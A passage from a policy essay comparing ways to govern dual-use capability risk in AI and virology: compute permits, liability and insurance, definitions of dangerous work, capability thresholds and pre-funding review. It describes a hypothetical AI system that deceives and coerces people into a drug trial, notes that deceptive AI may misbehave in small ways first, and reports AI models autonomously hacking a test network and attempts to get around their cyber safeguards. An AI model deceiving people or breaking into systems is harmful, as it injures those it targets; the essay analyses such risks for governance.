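The figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The ceiling also requires assessors who can tell a 1 per cent monthly risk from a 2 per cent one, and assessors that good could set a tax too. Weitzman argued more generally that planners need the same information to choose the right quantity as to choose the right price.

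### Permits for computing power

Because nobody can measure danger, some proposals would regulate compute, the processing done by the chips that train and run AI models. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a system based on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training, and developers would buy and trade permits for shares of it. Outside evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak ones would need more permits for the same amount of compute. Christoph argues that cloud companies already log and bill for compute, so inspectors could check it much as they check emissions at a smokestack.

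The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", a scenario for an international agreement, would also auction tradable permits to build robots or compute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes this scheme and finds it equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, because the state would pay the proceeds out to citizens. According to a review titled *Plan A by AI 2040*, the cap would let production grow fourfold each year, and permits would cost about $200,000 per robot in 2032. The reviewer largely endorses the plan but expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, partly because governments would argue over what counts as a robot.

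A carbon market works because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whoever emits it, for whatever purpose, this year or next. Compute has no such fixed relation to danger. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a compute cap left unchanged for two years would end up allowing training equivalent to 9 to 3,600 times as much compute as at the start. If compute grew fourfold each year, even the lowest estimate would imply a twelvefold yearly increase in what developers could do with their chips, unless the agreement also slowed research into better methods, as Plan A intends.

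Developers can also gain capability outside the training run that the permits cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how they can train a small model to imitate a larger one, or adapt a finished model with typically less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its original training. They can also let a model work longer on each problem, which *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the dominant way of producing capability at the frontier today. A permit scheme could count that compute too, but it would have to treat a million people asking for recipes differently from one person running a million attempts at an exploit.

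Efficiency creates a more basic difference. A steelmaker that produces the same steel with less carbon has done what the regulator wanted, but a developer that produces the same dangerous model with less compute has got around the cap. Permits would make finding such efficiencies more profitable. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want a permit market because it would reward efficiency. They would apply it only to running models, not training them, to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. They credit American limits on chip exports with pushing the Chinese developer DeepSeek to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. That result serves their aims, but it also suggests that limiting compute can lead developers to reach dangerous capabilities with less of it.

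Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and says that permits would be one layer among several. His adjustment for safeguards helps, but evaluators would still have to judge how dangerous each model is, and compute would mainly be the unit of billing. Compute is more useful for deciding whom to inspect. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it as one of the best options for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny. Virologists have no equivalent measure, since a dangerous ferret experiment and a harmless one may use the same cages and the same amount of electricity.

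### Guns that work as designed

A court can make a wrongdoer pay after the harm has happened, so nobody has to estimate the harm of each unit in advance. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives this as the main reason to prefer liability to a tax. Officials can estimate how much a tonne of carbon adds to climate risk, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil argues that with AI, people can often trace a harm to the system that caused it, but a developer's contribution to overall risk is hard to estimate. Liability also spares honest users the cost of a tax, at least until the developer raises its prices to cover expected lawsuits.

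The usual ground for a claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, failing to take a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. If a laboratory saves $10,000 by not replacing a filter and thereby adds a 1 per cent chance of a $2 million accident, it is negligent because the expected loss is $20,000. But when the only way to remove the danger is not to make the product, courts seldom treat the decision to make it as negligence.

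A manufacturer can also be liable for a defective design, often even if it took care. In many American states, the jury weighs the product's risks against its usefulness and considers whether a safer design was feasible. People who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting rock with explosives, must generally pay for the damage however careful they were. American gun cases show why courts have seldom applied this strict liability to the makers of dangerous products, even though it would seem to suit capability risks because the victim doesn't have to prove that anything was wrong.

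In December 1980 a robber shot and killed James Patterson, a clerk at a Dallas convenience store, with a cheap revolver made in West Germany. His mother sued the manufacturer and an American distributor for $500,000. Her lawyers accepted that the gun had worked properly, but argued that its design was defective because handguns cause so much death and injury for so little benefit. A federal judge dismissed the claim in *Patterson v. Rohm Gesellschaft* (1985).

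Buchmeyer held that under Texas law a jury could weigh a product's risk against its usefulness only if the product had a defect, meaning something wrong that the maker could fix. A car with a badly placed fuel tank is defective because the manufacturer could have moved the tank. Patterson's lawyers had not proposed a safer handgun, and Buchmeyer thought they couldn't, because a gun "by its very nature, must be dangerous". He was in effect applying a test of separability. He feared that without this requirement the lawyers' theory would extend to kitchen knives, whiskey and cars. He wrote that he personally believed handguns should be banned, but thought this was a job for legislatures rather than juries.

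Patterson's lawyers also attacked the way the companies sold guns. They cited a Louisiana federal trial court that had been willing to treat indiscriminate handgun sales as an "ultrahazardous" activity, an older term for "abnormally dangerous." Buchmeyer refused to follow it. Later that year, a federal appeals court rejected the theory under Louisiana law, and the Louisiana Court of Appeal then rejected it too. Maryland's highest court allowed claims against makers of cheap handguns useful mainly to criminals, but the state legislature overturned that ruling in 1988 and set up a board to decide which handguns could be sold in shops.

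In 2005, Congress passed the U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*, which bars lawsuits in federal and state courts against gun makers and sellers over harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of their products. Everytown Law (2026), which litigates for gun control, counts six exceptions and notes that numerous courts have held companies liable for their own wrongful conduct. One exception covers a seller who supplies a gun to someone likely to misuse it. The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft, would widen the immunity.

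An exploit vendor, or an AI developer whose model helped a criminal, could use the gun makers' defence that the product did what it was supposed to do and somebody else chose to commit the crime. The defence is weaker for a developer that runs the model on its own computers, because it can see what customers ask for, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, whereas Rohm had no control over a revolver it had sold 13 years before. A plaintiff could also point to a rival's better safeguards as the safer design that Patterson's lawyers lacked. These arguments are much weaker once the developer publishes the model for anyone to run.

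AI companies may also seek their own protection from liability. Bornstein and Bedi describe a proposal by Dean Ball that would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if the developers accept private safety certification.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

Liability can deter a company only up to the value of what it has to lose. Suppose a product has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. It would refuse to pay $20 million for a safeguard that removes the risk, even though the safeguard is worth five times that much to society.

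The gap grows as the product becomes more dangerous. If an upgrade raises the possible harm to $2 trillion, society's expected loss doubles to $200 million, but the company's stays at $5 million because the smaller harm would already have bankrupted it. The company gets the extra sales without any extra liability. The gap is wider for a university laboratory or a small spyware firm, which has much less to lose.

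Weil proposes that lawmakers require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A cautious insurer would then examine the system before release, and the developer would pay for the risk immediately through its premium. With $100 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion, the company in the example would face $15 million of expected loss instead of $5 million, if the insurer priced the risk correctly. The public would still bear most of the $100 million expected loss. Full cover may not exist, in which case requiring it would in effect ban the product. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, together held well under $1 trillion of capital in 2024.

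The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of US nuclear reactor operators and made them insure themselves up to the cap, leaving the public to bear anything beyond it. Weil thinks capping liability would be a mistake for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe by writing rules for it, but nobody yet knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI, so developers should face as much of the extreme risk as possible.

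His more original proposal is that courts should charge a company for the risk of catastrophe when a near miss causes smaller harm, because the company couldn't pay for the catastrophe itself. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial, harming each of them by $100,000, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would add the expected harm of $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim.

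Such an award would be 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil acknowledges that American courts dislike high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness, though he thinks legislatures or state courts could change this. The figure of 0.2 per cent would also be hard to defend, because a jury that settled on 0.02 per cent would award a tenth as much. He fairly replies that regulators have to make similar estimates and that a jury at least gets to see how the system failed, but the figure is still just as hard to estimate.

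The necessary award also depends on how often near misses happen. The $2 billion award makes the developer face the whole risk only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion. For the company with $50 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, ordinary damages leave $95 million of expected harm uncovered. Awards for near misses can make the company face that amount only if punishable near misses are at least 19 times as likely as the disaster. If they are rarer, the necessary award is more than the company has.

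Near misses are a less dependable warning for capability risks than for side-effect risks such as deception. A deceptive AI system might well misbehave in small ways before it misbehaves in a large one. But someone who uses published research to make a pandemic virus may give no warning, and the first serious attack could be the catastrophe. Weil accepts that his approach works badly when warnings are unlikely, or when the measures that prevent small harms do little to prevent large ones.

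Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see liability as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, and they worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new safeguards, whereas negligence mainly makes them adopt established ones. His argument is persuasive where a new safeguard could reduce the risk and a company could pay for the harm. For the largest capability risks, the gap-filling view seems closer to the truth.

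### Careless containment

Liability keeps much of its force when a company or laboratory could have prevented the harm and still had its product. A leaking virus laboratory is the clearest case. Better containment doesn't interfere with the research, experts can tell a court what good practice looks like, and the harm doesn't depend on a criminal's actions. Unlike a gun maker, the laboratory also carries out the dangerous activity itself, so a court might hold it strictly liable. Similarly, an AI developer that guarded a dangerous model's files poorly would have trouble blaming the harm on the nature of the product. However, Weil warns that companies may be unable to keep out hackers working for a powerful state, and he would add security rules and government help.

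Courts still limit who can collect damages. In a British case from the 1960s, auctioneers sued a research institute at Pirbright in Surrey after foot-and-mouth disease closed the local cattle markets. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the institute had carelessly let the virus escape. He held that it would owe a duty to farmers whose cattle might catch the disease, but not to auctioneers who had only lost business. Lost business would be a large part of the cost of any pandemic, so a laboratory that started one could avoid paying for much of the damage even if it had the money.

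## Defining dangerous work by list, outcome, purpose or threshold

With taxes and lawsuits, a company or a jury can decide what is too dangerous. But a ban or an approval requirement needs a definition, written in advance, of the work it covers. Any definition will cover some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. Officials can adjust a soot limit that turns out to be wrong. But for a capability risk, they have to describe something the maker wants, often before it exists, and it may look the same whether an honest user or an attacker has it.

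### Named pathogens

The simplest way to define dangerous work is with a list. *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012) reports that the 2012 US policy on dual-use research of concern applied to 15 named agents and toxins. Scientists can check such a list quickly, and different officials should interpret it the same way.

A list of organisms also covers harmless work, because it applies whatever people do with them. The Federal Select Agent Program has had to exclude weakened strains one by one, including an anthrax strain that vets use to vaccinate livestock. The 2012 policy avoided most such errors by requiring review of research on its 15 listed agents only if the work would make the agent more harmful, for example by making it deadlier or more transmissible.

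The second test applied only to pathogens on the list. The list included dangerous strains of bird flu, so the ferret experiments would have qualified. It did not include mousepox or any coronavirus, though SARS had killed nearly 800 people about a decade earlier.

Genetic engineering makes this problem worse, because a list can't include an agent that nobody has thought of yet. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, point out that evolution may limit the virulence of natural pathogens, since extreme virulence can harm a pathogen's own long-term prospects. Engineers don't face this limit. The paper cites a prediction in a 2006 National Academies report that people would be able to make agents as virulent as any found in nature, and perhaps far worse.

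In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that replaced the short list with broad categories. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found that experts disagreed about whether this made the rules clearer. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, thought the new version was more specific in many ways and gave it an A minus. The virologist Anice Lowen called its wider scope reasonable but worried that the instructions for assessing some experiments were ambiguous, making it hard to predict how different universities and officials would apply them. She expected the policy to lead to more reviews and slow research down.

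Lists of AI models go out of date even faster. The US order of June 2026 named two Anthropic models, so it did not cover a rival's model with the same capabilities.

### The seven experiments of concern

Officials can instead define dangerous work by its result. The best-known attempt is the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired its committee. The council is part of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science.

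The committee wanted experts to review any experiment with microbes that would do one of seven things: show how to make a vaccine ineffective, give a pathogen resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more virulent, make it more transmissible, change which species it can infect, help it evade detection, or help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. Later US policies have kept this approach, and the funding ban of July 2026 also names seven outcomes.

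These categories apply to any microbe, including undiscovered ones. The mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice would clearly have fallen into one of them. But to recognize that from the proposal, a reviewer would have had to foresee a result that surprised the scientists.

The categories also cover a great deal of ordinary science. According to the National Academies, most experiments on disease-causing bacteria and viruses are meant to find out what makes them cause disease. Read literally, the second category could include the routine laboratory practice of giving harmless bacteria resistance to an antibiotic to see which cells have taken up a new gene. The fourth does not say how large an increase in transmissibility has to be, so it treats a slight increase in a mild virus the same as a large increase in a deadly one.

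Even good forecasters would raise many false alarms, because dangerous experiments are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 proposals would produce something dangerous, and reviewers flag 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. They will flag 8 dangerous projects and about 500 harmless ones, and miss 2 dangerous ones. Fewer than one in 60 flagged projects would be dangerous, which makes an automatic ban on everything flagged hard to defend.

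The Fink committee preferred self-governance to a regulation defining forbidden research, because it argued that judging such work takes scientific expertise and has to happen case by case. It wanted the seven categories to start a discussion, and insisted that they should not become a new class of "sensitive but unclassified" research. Vague categories are easier to accept for that purpose. The vagueness becomes more serious when a later government attaches penalties to similar words, because a scientist can then lose a grant over a disagreement about what an experiment was likely to do.

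Pannu and colleagues apply the outcome approach to AI. They would ask whether a model meaningfully raises the chance of a pandemic or similar disaster, "regardless of human intent".

### The general purpose criterion

The two main treaties on biological and chemical weapons prohibit agents and chemicals according to the purpose for which someone holds them, not according to what they are. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids governments to develop or keep biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities suit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

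The purpose criterion covers new weapons automatically. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which was not on the chemical treaty's lists. The agent was already illegal as a weapon because of its purpose, and governments added Novichok agents to the lists the following year. The lists are still needed, mainly to determine which chemicals governments must declare and which factories inspectors visit.

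Defining dangerous work by purpose is in principle the best match for capability risk, because the same capability is useful or harmful depending on who has it and why. In the earlier example of a software tool with 1,000 honest users and two attackers, a rule that stopped only the attackers would raise the net gain from 400 to 1,000, which no filter or cap could match. Applying that rule requires someone to know which users are the attackers.

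The Soviet Union showed how badly this can go wrong. It was an original party to the Biological Weapons Convention and one of the governments that kept the treaty's official documents, yet from 1972 until at least 1992 it ran Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme under civilian cover. The National Research Council reports that by the early 1990s the wider Soviet effort involved more than 60,000 people and had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax spores. When anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the plant. President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

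An inspector who had got in could have inferred the purpose from the quantity of anthrax spores. No vaccine laboratory needs hundreds of tons, and the treaty's reference to quantities allows inspectors to use such evidence. Purpose is much harder to judge at the research stage, where the council thought that nobody could draw the line between legitimate and forbidden work in advance or check from a distance whether work had crossed it. Quantity is also weaker evidence of purpose for things that people can copy. A small sample of a virus can grow into a large one, and a single copy of an AI model's weights is enough to run it on thousands of machines.

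In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies to see when governments could agree to control them. They asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. They also asked how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology, since inspectors of a widely used technology will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement. Some of the results are below.

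| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian? | Military use | Civilian use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1970–2020 | Yes | Narrow | Narrow | Agreements, with various checks |
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | No | Narrow | Narrow | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | No | Narrow | Wide | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, 1953–2020 | No | Narrow | Wide | Agreement without verification |
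| Cyber, 1969–2020 | No | Wide | Wide | No agreement |

Chemical and biological weapons get the same scores but had different results, so something else must matter too. Vaynman and Volpe count the biological case as only moderate support for their theory. One likely reason is bulk, because a chemical arsenal fit for a war takes large factories and thousands of tons of material. The cyber result fits the theory well and suggests that a purpose rule for hacking tools would be very hard to enforce between governments, because an inspector would have to examine the computers that run a country's army and banks.

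Military and civilian technologies can become easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States would not accept a freeze on missiles without inspecting both, the Soviets refused inspections, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

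The general purpose criterion would leave a large gap even if the holder's purpose were known perfectly. It depends on what the holder intends, but much capability risk comes from what other people do with the holder's work. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to prevent a pandemic, so their experiments would have passed a purpose test regardless of whether somebody might copy them.

### Wassenaar and "intrusion software"

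Export officials prefer to judge a product by its design rather than by its owner's motives. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 governments that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each member controls under its own laws. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the group added "intrusion software" to its lists.

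To count as intrusion software, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The rule controlled products specially designed to generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The drafters seem to have wanted to cover the vendor's control system without treating every infected phone as an illegal export.

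Defenders' work fits the same description. Testers hired to break into a bank use software that evades its protections. A researcher who tells a foreign software maker how to exploit a flaw in its product may be exporting technology for developing intrusion software. The US Commerce Department proposed strict rules to implement the controls in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences, partly because its own engineers discuss flaws across borders. That autumn Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers show flaws to phone makers, because taking exploits out of Japan was legally difficult.

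The department withdrew its proposal, and the United States renegotiated the controls with the other members. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting flaws to those who can fix them) or "cyber incident response" (helping the victims of attacks). They also narrowed the control on software for operating intrusion tools so that it covered only software for commanding and controlling them. The American rules that took effect in 2022 added a licence exception for most cybersecurity exports, with tighter limits for some governments and for exporters who know the buyer plans an unauthorised attack.

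The exemptions reintroduced purpose and users into a rule that had been written to rely on a technical description alone. This was probably unavoidable, since an exploit in a bug report can contain the same code as an exploit in spyware. Officials therefore again face the difficulty of establishing purpose whenever a vendor claims its work is defensive.

The words "specially designed" create the opposite error, because rules based on dangerous design tend to miss capabilities that arise as by-products. The phrase fits a spyware vendor's control panel, but on a plain reading it does not cover a general model such as Claude Mythos Preview, which writes exploits because it is good at programming.

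### Compute thresholds

A threshold classifies a model by how much of something it has, regardless of what the model is for. Training compute is the easiest quantity to count. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and often estimate it as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

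The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶, so a model trained with a number of operations between the two would exceed only the EU threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10²⁶ for reporting, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

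The EU AI Act uses compute as a proxy for capability. It ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer whose model is over the compute threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. Officials need evidence about capability to decide either case.

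The definition is a clear legal statement of capability risk because it ties the danger to what developers compete to improve. Its weakness is that it compares models with each other. A model that can break into hospitals may drop out of the most advanced group when a rival builds something better, but it would be no less dangerous to hospitals unless they had improved their defences in the meantime.

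The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) proposed several alternative triggers for scrutinising biological AI models, which work with genetic sequences and proteins. A model would qualify if its developer claimed a worrying capability, if it had trained on highly sensitive data, or if its training used more than 10²³ operations. With more than one trigger, a small model trained on highly sensitive data still qualifies even if its training used little compute. The trigger based on developers' claims is easy to apply, but it gives them a reason to keep quiet about what their models can do. The center expected the compute threshold to need regular revision.

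It also suggested using existing performance tests as safety tests. A model that predicts which variants of a virus will escape current vaccines could help design better vaccines, and the same score measures its value to both vaccine makers and attackers. Using existing tests saves evaluators some work, but it leaves regulators with no separate measure of danger that they could limit without also limiting usefulness.

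A model can cross a threshold after its developer has released it. Pannu and colleagues describe a genetic model whose academic developers excluded data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms when they trained it. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on such viruses. A check of the original model, though accurate, would soon have been out of date.

### Capability thresholds and the Zero Energy test

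Developers' safety policies mostly base thresholds on what a model can do. OpenAI has a "High" level for cyber capability and a "Critical" level above it. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached this level.

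This definition describes the danger far better than a count of operations does, but it depends on words such as "many" and "well-defended", which mean little until somebody builds a test for them.

The British government's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing AI models' cyber abilities. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's earlier test networks had contained a weak path for models to find (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Zero Energy had no such path and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

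The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had broken into the test network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before on its test networks.

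The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure the underlying ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A customer using the public version would have to get past the safeguards, and a real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

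If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were less than about 78 per cent, it would have had a less than 5 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Its twelve successes are therefore strong evidence about this network, though weaker evidence about others. The institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical. The results fit the part of the definition about new attacks on well-defended targets better than the part about many real-world systems, since Zero Energy was a single simulation. But either part is enough to meet the definition, and the head start does not seem a good reason to dismiss a model that succeeded every time.

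Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to rely more on safeguards. OpenAI reported in September that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. The company can use the capability threshold to decide when it needs such measures, but not to judge whether they are good enough.

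### Checking a threshold before the capability exists

Compute is the only threshold that a regulator can check before training starts, because a developer has to plan and pay for the chips in advance. The EU law uses this advantage by requiring the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. But compute is only a loose guide to what the finished model will be able to do.

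Testers can measure a capability only in a model that already has it. Testing at that point is often early enough to control release, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before its launch. But it is too late to prevent theft of the weights or misuse by the developer's own staff. OpenAI's policy therefore calls for safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the company has to predict that a model will reach the threshold before it does.

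Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder simulations, and a model completed the hardest in November. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

A developer can allow for bad forecasts by setting a warning line below the dangerous level. Suppose a model's ability doubles every three months, the developer tests it every three months, and new safeguards take three months to build. A model just under the warning line at one test could be twice as capable by the next, and twice as capable again before the safeguards are ready. The line therefore has to be at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the test misses half of the model's real ability, the line has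 to be at an eighth, where it will also flag many models that are far from dangerous. The developer could raise the line by testing more often or having safeguards ready in advance.

Virologists have less room to set a warning threshold. They can study a weakened or distantly related virus first, but it may not behave like the one that worries them. They may not learn that an experiment has become work the 2026 US policy forbids until the resulting virus is already in the laboratory.

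## Expert review before the work begins

However a government defines dangerous work, someone has to apply the definition to particular projects. In American biology, experts have mostly done this by reading the plan before the experiment starts and approving it, changing it or turning it down. Review has an advantage over taxes and lists when the intended capability is itself dangerous. Reviewers can ask why the scientists want that capability and whether a safer experiment would answer the same question, although they can do this only for projects that reach them.

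### From the laboratory to the funder

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants to learn how a strain of bird flu could come to spread between mammals. Under the 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), the federal agency funding the work had to identify the risk by reviewing its own grants. A companion policy in 2014 assigned the first steps to scientists and their institutions. Akst explains in *Dangerous Research Regs Released* that federally funded scientists working with any of the 15 listed agents had to alert their institution to possible misuse, and the institution then decided whether the project was DURC.

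If the university decided that it did, the university wrote a plan to reduce the risk, which the funder had to approve. The plan might change the experiment, tighten security, or have the scientists test whether existing drugs and vaccines work against the organism.

In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, added another check, Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), for a smaller group of projects. It applied to proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This is a germ that somebody has made more transmissible or more virulent, and that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. Natural strains didn't count as enhanced, and the framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

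*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how a proposal moved through this framework. Ordinary peer reviewers first judged the science. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this work, a programme officer then looked for signs that the framework applied, and a committee decided whether to refer the proposal to HHS. There, a group of officials from several disciplines assessed it against eight criteria and advised NIAID, which did not have to follow the advice. If NIAID funded the proposal, it wrote conditions into the grant and checked on them through its usual progress reports.

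One criterion was that no equally effective and safer method could answer the same question, which amounts to a test of separability. The pathogen also had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic, because scientists learn little about natural threats by building a virus that would never arise in nature. The group also had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident.

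The broader policy of May 2024 was meant to replace all of these.

| Policy | Work covered | Who spots it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DURC, 2012 | 15 agents, seven kinds of result | The funding agency | The funding agency |
| DURC, 2014 | The same | The researcher | The institution classifies it, and the funder approves the safety plan |
| P3CO, 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | The funding agency | The funding agency, after advice from HHS |
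| Combined policy, 2024 | Both groups, with many more agents | The researcher, then the institution | The funder, after higher federal review of the most dangerous work |

### Four projects in seven years

P3CO reviewed four projects. The official record is *Research Reviews*, a web page of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the HHS office that ran the reviews. Two of the projects involved bird flu and had been on hold since a funding pause in 2014. In 2018 the reviewers found both acceptable if the scientists made changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and concluded that no safer method would work as well. NIAID released the money the following year. The other two reached the group in 2019 and 2024, and it rejected the parts that involved enhanced pathogens. NIAID paid for the rest of the 2019 project and for none of the 2024 one.

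The reviewers therefore turned down the most dangerous work in half the projects they saw. However, the official accounts of the 2019 project conflict. In 2023, GAO reported that the reviewers had found it acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH funded it after the scientists switched to other methods. HHS doesn't publish the details of proposals it declines to fund, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

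Four is far fewer than the 21 projects that NIH identified in 2014 as containing experiments subject to the pause. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH also supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving DURC-listed agents between late 2017 and mid-2024. Neither comparison proves that NIAID missed anything, because the 2014 pause used a broader definition than P3CO did, and the DURC list includes toxins, which can't spread from person to person. Scientists whose proposals NIAID flagged could also remove the worrying experiment instead of going before the HHS group, so some of the framework's effect wouldn't appear in the count.

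The main weakness the 2023 audit found was in referral. The HHS group could consider only what funders sent it, and nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". An expert told GAO that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". An experiment with a 30 per cent chance of producing a pandemic-capable virus would escape review on either reading. Yet ten such experiments would have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one such virus.

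HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the wording was adequate, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. GAO also objected that HHS would not tell the public who its reviewers were or how they applied the criteria. HHS kept this secret because some staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, but the secrecy prevented GAO from judging whether the group had the right expertise. HHS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations on these points and had not carried them out by December 2025.

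A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation, to study bat coronaviruses shows how much depended on the forecast. NIH officials told GAO that P3CO did not apply because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people, and because the officials did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans. In 2021, NIH told Congress that mice infected with an altered virus had unexpectedly become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, as its grant required. EcoHealth disputed the charge. NIH also said that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic. The case shows that a grant condition is an unreliable safeguard if the grantee and the funder disagree about whether the grantee has met it.

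### Boston University's modified coronavirus

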